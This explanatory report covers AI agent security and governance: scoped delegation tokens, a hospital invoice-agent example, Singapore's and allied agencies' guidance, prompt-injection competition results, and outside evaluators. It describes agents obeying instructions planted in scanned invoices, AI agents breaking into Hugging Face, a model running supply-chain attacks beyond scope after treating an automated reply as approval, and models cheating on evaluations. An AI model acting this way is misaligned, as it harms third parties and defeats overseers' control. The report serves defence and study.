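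These methods would have hindered part of the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents got in partly by using credentials that people had left online, which would not have worked if they had been tied to a secret key the agents lacked. The methods would not have fixed the unknown software flaws that the agents also used.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), points out that most existing identity systems fix permissions in advance and assume a single user. These systems do not easily handle an agent that works for several people with different permissions, or that creates further agents. A consumer website may also be unable to tell a customer from an agent using the customer's password. Work on credentials that link an agent to its user is still at an early stage.

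### Two agents and a folder of invoices

In this invented example, Nadia works in a hospital's accounts department, where she can read and approve every supplier's invoice and pay up to $5,000. She asks an invoice agent to look for duplicates among September's 240 invoices. Forty of the invoices are scans, so the invoice agent hands them to a scanning agent that extracts text from images.

The invoice agent first proves its own identity to the hospital's authorisation server, the software that issues tokens. Nadia approves its request, and the server issues a token for reading September's invoices. When the invoice agent hands over the scans, it does not share this token. It asks the server for a new one in the scanning agent's name, and the server checks that each set of permissions fits inside the next:

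scanning agent's permissions ⊆ invoice agent's permissions ⊆ Nadia's permissions

| Permission | Nadia | Invoice agent | Scanning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | All | September's 240 | The 40 scans |
| Approve invoices | Yes | No | No |
| Make payments | Up to $5,000 | No | No |
| Delegate | Yes | Only reading, to the scanning agent | No |
| Expiry | When she changes jobs | After one hour | After ten minutes |

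IMDA recommends that authorisations generally be non-transferable. This still allows delegation in which each agent gets a new, narrower token. Engineers are working on a standard, Transaction Tokens, that would carry the details of the original authorisation along a chain of agents and help narrow it at each step.

Suppose a scan contains a hidden instruction to approve a payment to a forger. The scanning agent may obey, but the invoice system will reject the approval because the agent's token only permits reading. The token can't stop the scanning agent from misreporting an amount, though, which could cause the invoice agent to miss a duplicate.

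The server also has to check the person behind the request. Otherwise, someone with few permissions could get a more powerful agent to act for them, a weakness known as the confused deputy. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre and agencies in four other countries, gives the example of an agent that installs software updates. A malicious employee outside the IT team asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent has permission to delete the logs, so it deletes them.

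For each request, the hospital's invoice system should log the time, the invoice, the action and whether it was allowed. It should also record that the scanning agent was acting for the invoice agent, which was acting for Nadia. The system should log refused requests too, because an attempt to approve a payment could be the first sign of the forged scan. Neither agent should be able to write to the log.

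Suppose Nadia cancels the task four minutes after the scanning agent starts. The server should revoke both tokens, because the scanning agent's authority comes from the invoice agent's. If the invoice system checks every request with the server, the scanning agent's next request fails. If it accepts any unexpired token without checking, the scanning agent can keep reading for six more minutes. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend checking every request, although the hospital then depends on the server always being available.

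Revocation also does not retrieve data the agent has already read. The scanning agent scans one invoice every 15 seconds and has already read 16, so the hospital has to delete any copies separately.

### Singapore's framework for deploying organisations

Singapore launched its framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from the country's digital ministry, calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind for companies. IMDA published version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. It applies to organisations that buy agents as well as those that build them, and has four dimensions:

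- Assess the risks and set limits before deployment.
- Make humans meaningfully accountable.
- Use technical controls and processes throughout the agent's life.
- Enable users to take responsibility for how they use agents.

The organisation that deploys an agent and the people who oversee it remain accountable for what it does. IMDA suggests that leaders decide which uses to permit, product teams test and monitor the agent, security teams set minimum protections, and users follow the rules and report faults. If the agent comes from a supplier, the contract should specify who is responsible for security, performance and data protection. When a supplier discloses too little, the organisation can restrict the agent's access to sensitive data or look for another product.

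Before launch, the organisation estimates how likely an error is and how much harm it could do. Both depend on the agent's data, its freedom to choose steps and whether people can reverse its actions. The organisation then limits the agent's access, preferably in software and not just through instructions. Tests should cover whether the agent completes its tasks, follows the rules, uses its tools correctly and copes with unusual conditions.

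After launch, the organisation releases the agent gradually and monitors it. Version 1.5 adds a process for reviewing changes, because a small change to one agent can affect others that depend on it. Version 1.5 also recommends monitoring the human reviewers, such as by tracking how often they reject an action and how quickly they respond.

The framework includes case studies from companies. At Bank of Singapore, agents read tax submissions, company reports and other documents and draft a memo on where a client's wealth came from. They start only when a set workflow triggers them, and staff check the memo and make every decision. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, sets its payroll agent's limits in a credential that its human resources director issues each month. The credential lists the employee records the agent may use and the maximum total transfer, and secure hardware blocks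 anything beyond these limits.

Dayos, a business software company, sorts requests to its IT helpdesk by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles 60% of them, including password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It is not allowed to work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

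Dayos treats the first group as fully reversible and reviews a sample every two weeks. Calling password resets fully reversible seems optimistic. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, Dayos can change it back but can't undo whatever the impostor read or copied in the meantime. The case is an example of how to set up tiers of risk, but Dayos reports only that it saves $121,000 a year in licence fees and gives no rate of wrongly handled requests, so readers can't judge how well the tiers work.

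### Advice from the cyber security agencies

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the American cyber security agency, released the joint guidance with the National Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

ASD's ACSC and its partners give more cautious advice than Singapore. They say organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. Organisations should also consider whether they need an agent at all, since it may be safer to simplify or eliminate a repetitive task than to automate it. Until security methods and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to prioritise reversibility and containment over efficiency.

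Taken literally, this would rule out Bank of Singapore's system, because clients' tax documents are sensitive. IMDA accepts such uses if the agent's powers are narrow and people make the decisions. The difference matters to hospitals and banks, where much of the useful work involves sensitive data.

The joint guidance isn't entirely consistent on this point. It also recommends that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that a person as well as the agents approve high-stakes ones. These controls would be unnecessary if organisations used agents only for low-risk tasks. The most sensible reading is that organisations should start with low-risk work and apply the stricter controls if they move on to riskier work.

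The agencies also want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. Training a model to ask when it is unsure, as Anthropic does, can supplement such a rule but should not replace it. In July ASD's ACSC (2026) followed up with advice on live monitoring, alerts for unusual behaviour and ways to halt an agent.

### A sequence of work for a hospital

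Nadia's hospital could combine the Singaporean and joint advice in the following sequence. The numbers are only examples.

1. **Scope.** The hospital starts with suppliers' invoices and excludes patients' bills, which can reveal a diagnosis. It writes down that the agent may flag duplicates but may not approve, change or pay anything, and names the person who answers for it. It also checks whether an ordinary program that compares invoice numbers would be enough.
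2. **Access.** The agent gets its own identity in a central register, permission to read certain invoices, and tokens that expire when the job ends. The payment system rejects it whatever its instructions say.
3. **Test.** Staff run the agent on a copy of the invoice system with real duplicates, near-duplicates and planted instructions. They also try to make it do forbidden things. The hospital sets the pass mark in advance, such as finding 95% of duplicates and allowing no forbidden action in 300 varied attempts.
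4. **Staged release.** For the first month, the agent only produces a list, which staff compare with their own checks. If the results are good, it may put suspected duplicates on hold, and staff can lift the hold. A serious failure sends it back to the previous stage.
5. **Monitoring.** Refused requests and unusual numbers of holds trigger an alert. Staff recheck a random sample of invoices, including some that the agent did not flag. The hospital repeats the tests whenever the supplier changes the model.
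6. **Shutdown.** Named staff can stop the agent at any hour without asking a manager. They revoke its identity and tokens, end its running tasks, lift its holds and preserve the logs. The hospital practises this, and employees keep checking some invoices by hand so that they can take over.

The hospital also has to monitor the reviewers. A low rejection rate does not prove that they are inattentive, so the hospital should plant some wrong holds and count how many of those the reviewers reject.

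A bank could follow the same sequence, but an agent that moves money needs approval before each significant payment, because the bank may not get the money back. In patient care, stopping can be dangerous, so if an agent that orders medicines halts at 3 a.m. to ask a question, someone has to be on duty to answer it. The joint guidance therefore recommends that systems keep some functions running when others fail.

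### Can voluntary guidance make agents safer?

Neither Singapore's framework nor the joint guidance is binding, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations are still legally accountable for their agents' actions. Buyers can also turn the guidance into contract terms, for example by requiring every agent to have its own identity and a usable log. A large hospital group could probably insist on this, but a small clinic may have to accept whatever its supplier offers.

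The guidance's vagueness is arguably a bigger weakness than its lack of legal force. IMDA leaves each organisation to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable, and the cyber agencies set no numerical limit for "low-risk". A company could honestly claim to follow both sets of guidance and still release a poor agent. Making the guidance compulsory would not help much until someone specified what counts as compliance.

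Standards are also arriving after the products. Google released its browsing agent in January, before NIST published the concept paper, and Anthropic made auto mode the default for many users in August. By the time a standard for agent identity is ready, many people will be used to giving agents their passwords.

NIST replies that organisations can already build on existing standards such as OAuth 2.0 and SPIFFE. This answer suits Nadia's hospital, which controls the invoice system and the server that issues the tokens. It is less helpful to a hotel that receives requests from unknown agents, or to companies whose agents delegate work to one another, because those cases depend on standards still in development. Waiting for those standards does have a benefit, since one written too early could commit everyone to a poor design.

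The most serious objection to identity controls is that they do not stop an agent from misusing access it legitimately has. One reader commented on NIST's blog post that permissions limit what an agent can reach but not how it uses that access. NIST concedes that even an agent with strictly limited authorisation may exploit a software flaw or find forgotten credentials.

In a case from August, an AI assistant in Australia booked gym classes for its user beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not reverse it. A booking system that properly checked each customer's permissions should have refused both actions, whether they came from a person or an agent.

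Permissions would not have helped if the assistant had cancelled one of the user's own classes to make room for another. The user needs to be able to cancel classes, so an assistant acting for them may need that permission too. Preventing this mistake requires either checking the action against the user's request, as auto mode and the critic in Chrome do, or asking the user before cancelling anything.

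## What outsiders can check: attack competitions, disclosure surveys and independent evaluators

A company that buys an agent with such a check usually has only the developer's word for how well the check works, because the developer chose the tests, keeps the logs and decides what to publish. Outsiders can attack the agent themselves, compare what different developers disclose, or ask to examine the developer's internal evidence.

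### What attack competitions found

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models, ran a competition with $171,800 in prizes for attacks on AI agents. The sponsors included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, without knowing which model each agent used.

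*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that participants in an attack competition made about 1.8 million attempts, of which more than 62,000 succeeded. An attempt succeeded if the agent broke a rule of its job, for example by revealing private data. Every model eventually failed in every scenario. Instructions planted in outside content succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for direct messages. An expense agent is exposed to such planted instructions because it has to read other people's invoices.

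More capable models resisted attacks only slightly better, and not consistently. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o but not correspondingly more resistant. Extra reasoning helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet a little and o3-mini hardly at all. A company therefore can't assume that a more capable model will make its agent more secure.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later Gray Swan competition with 13 newer models. The competition covered only planted instructions, and success was generally harder because the agent's final answer also had to show the user no sign of the attack. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and was again only weakly related to model capability.

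About 3% of attempts succeeded in each competition. The models, scenarios and rules for success all changed between the two, so the similar rates don't show that security stayed the same.

In the later competition, attackers saw the whole conversation in advance and knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers rarely know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning switched off. An agent that resists every planted instruction may still be overeager, which neither competition was designed to measure.

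Gray Swan ran further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). The report also describes a three-week bug bounty on the agent harnesses that customers use. That should tell buyers more than attacks on a model in a simulated job, because it also tests the developer's other defences.

### One attempt and a hundred

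A success rate of 0.5% per attempt understates the risk because an attacker can try again. The risk grows with repeated attempts, just as the risk of harm grows over a long task. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 50% after 69 attempts and about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) after 100.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
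|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% (lowest in the later competition) | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 8.5% (highest in the later competition) | 59% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Zou and colleagues saw the same pattern when they replayed selected strong attacks against 19 models. With one try per scenario, the models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios. With ten tries, most of the models broke their rules in close to 100% of them.

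Real attempts are rarely independent. The same text may fail twice for the same reason, in which case the table overstates the attacker's chance of success, but an attacker who learns from each failure will succeed more often than the table shows. In the later competition, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so the participants as a group neither ran out of ideas nor became more successful per attempt. However, Dziemian and colleagues note that a few skilled people had a large influence on the results, so the average rate probably understates what one of them could do.

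The number of attempts an attacker can make also depends on how the attack reaches the agent. A developer can suspend the account of someone who keeps attacking the agent directly. But a forger who plants an instruction in an invoice and sends it to 10,000 companies makes 10,000 attempts through the accounts of innocent users. A single payment may be enough to make the attack worthwhile.

OpenAI reports the risk over repeated attempts for GPT-6 Astra. Gray Swan tested the model on 1,810 attacks selected from its early 2026 rounds. Averaged across scenarios, OpenAI's system card gives an 8.5% chance that at least one attack in 15 attempts succeeds against Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

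The average doesn't show what would happen after the fifteenth attempt. If every scenario were equally weak, 8.5% would mean a success rate of about 0.6% per attempt, and at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 45% of the time. If Astra always failed in 8.5% of the scenarios and never in the others, more attempts would not raise the success rate, and a customer could avoid the problem by keeping the agent away from the tasks in those scenarios.

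### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Every model faces the same 1,810 attacks, so a developer can tell whether a new version is better or worse than the last. But participants wrote the attacks months before Astra's release, presumably against older models, so nobody had looked for Astra's own weaknesses. An adaptive attacker would look for them by studying the agent and changing the attack after each response.

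Developers can also train a model until it passes a fixed test. Dziemian and colleagues cite research in which adaptive attackers easily got past defences against which no attack had reportedly succeeded. Gray Swan keeps most of its attack texts private and plans new scenarios for each round, which should make it slower to train a model to pass its tests.

OpenAI's own figures suggest how much the choice of attacker matters. The company uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker, both to train its models and to test them. In the GPT-Red test, the share of planted instructions that worked fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. On Gray Swan's attacks, the improvement from Sol to Astra was only about threefold. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different scenarios and count attempts differently, but the gap is what one would expect if a model learned to resist the attacker it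 trained against better than it resists others.

Adaptive tests are harder to repeat than fixed ones because the result depends on who takes part and how large the prize is. If attackers succeed less often between rounds, the models may be more secure, or the best attackers may not have taken part. Fixed tests are therefore better for catching a version that has become worse, while tests with new attackers are better for deciding whether to release one. Apollo Research's retest of auto mode, which used attacks that Anthropic had never received, was a useful compromise.

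### What disclosure surveys can count

People who cannot attack an agent can still read what its developer has published. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) compiles this information for 30 products, chosen because they are highly agentic and widely used, in six categories: legal matters, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with other systems, evaluation, and safety. Focusing on popular products is sensible because their failures would affect the most people, but it leaves out many of the smaller suppliers from which a clinic might buy an invoice agent. Its selection rules also changed substantially after the 2024 edition, so a difference in totals between the two editions may not reflect a change in developers' behaviour.

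The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* grades companies instead of products. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, partly for its relative transparency, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI came first in risk assessment because of its broad set of evaluations and varied work with external testers.

The institute published these grades in July, the same month that agents in one of OpenAI's evaluations broke into Hugging Face. The grade may still have been fair as a comparison between companies. But reviewers who count a company's evaluations and the outsiders it invites can easily miss that one of those evaluations is itself dangerous.

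Counting documents also fails to distinguish a developer that tests thoroughly and publishes nothing from one that never tests, and a long report counts as disclosure even if its tests are weak. A survey that records only whether a system card exists also misses later revisions to it. OpenAI's change log for the GPT-6 Astra system card lists six changes in September alone. The company corrected health scores that a misconfiguration had distorted, removed a comparison chart and expanded its account of what the alignment tests could not establish.

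In its summary, OpenAI claims that Astra received about half as many serious flags as Sol. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, this claim rests on 34 flags for Astra and 73 for Sol in 54,218 tasks, and Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials. A company worried about stolen passwords would want to know about the credential searches, but neither the summary nor a tick in a survey would reveal them.

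### What AISI found in GPT-6 Astra

Before Astra's public release, AISI tested whether it would carry out supply chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. The test was a simulation that touched no live systems. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed such an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none.

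These percentages are consistent with 14, 3 and 0 out of 48 runs. If AISI ran each model 48 times, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol. The rates would then be quite uncertain, but the difference between the two models would probably be real.

The 29.2% figure measures what the model tends to do when nothing stops it, not how often customers should expect attacks, because AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity. AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

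Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. A person who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks. But even when AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

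OpenAI's own test for this kind of behaviour, which used hidden targets in ExploitGym, had found no attacks by Astra. The two results are compatible because they come from different tasks, but they show why a second tester is useful, particularly one who did not design the model's training.

AISI also measures what models can do when asked. In December it reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists caveats, including that no security staff were defending the network. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

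Outside evaluators make mistakes too. AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It also found that in 10 of 122 runs of one of its own tests, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet. An evaluator with access to dangerous models therefore needs containment about as good as the developer's.

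### Evaluators inside the companies

Pre-release tests cannot show how a company trains its models or responds to alarms. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised the same.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). One clause encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to a CNBC report copied by Formosa Deportiva (*AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, 2026). That wording does not specify who counts as independent or what the auditor must publish.

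The companies later agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported on 3 December that the companies would hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027.

Anthropic has gone furthest in carrying out its pledge. In October it gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. It also encourages staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues.

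OpenAI announced four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table combines UA.News' account of METR's work at Anthropic with OpenAI's terms as thezvi reports them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | Subject | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Anthropic may remove customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture |
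| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI may redact confidential information, and must confirm what staff say before Apollo relies on it in print |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Six weeks, with no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
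| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Its findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with them, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list.

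thezvi's most important criticism is that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Such a check would have mattered on 27 June, when OpenAI staff knew about the agents' message board and let the test continue. An assessor limited to models and training data could have found the agents' messages but might never have learned that people had read them and decided not to act.

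Even with wide access, METR's team of six cannot read everything. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the team will spend most of its time keeping up. Large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Krell's objection is fair if people treat METR's work as an audit of the whole company, but weaker if METR examines a few important claims in depth.

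None of these embedded evaluators appears to have published a full assessment by early December. Apollo's team of six will stay at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), so its work should run until about March 2027.

### Who pays, who publishes and who can stop a release

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, a specialist AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for this work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture have also run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture's joint group with Anthropic seems to fail that test, whatever the quality of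 Faculty's work.

Nonprofits with their own funding avoid part of the problem, and Anthropic has discussed pilots with some of them. But they still depend on the company for access, computing power and future invitations. Even METR, which took no fee for its Hugging Face inquiry, had future invitations in mind while drafting its report.

The main dispute has been over publication. Amodei had written that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people who said that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions, but it reserved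 the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports but said it redacts confidential information.

Companies have real secrets to protect, but the same fact, such as how a monitor works or which actions it misses, can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. If OpenAI removes the evidence behind a finding, Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Readers then know that something is missing, but they have to trust Apollo's judgement of how much it matters. METR's terms with Anthropic are better in this respect, because they limit redactions to a few categories and let METR state publicly whether a removal was justified.

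What evaluators learn also depends on whether employees feel free to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for violating its policies on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Even if OpenAI is right, other employees may now hesitate to answer evaluators' questions.

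Neither company appears to have given an outside evaluator the power to stop a release. AISI tested Astra before the launch, and OpenAI launched it with its safeguards switched on. OpenAI itself decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI's safety and security committee has the authority to delay a model. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), Zico Kolter testified at a trial involving Altman that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. It is unclear which models these were or why the committee intervened. Kolter is also a senior author of the later Gray Swan competition paper, so the same people sometimes check AI companies from both inside and outside.

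A court can order a company to hand over documents or change its conduct, which invited evaluators cannot do. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". But lawsuits are slow, and this one began four months after the attack.
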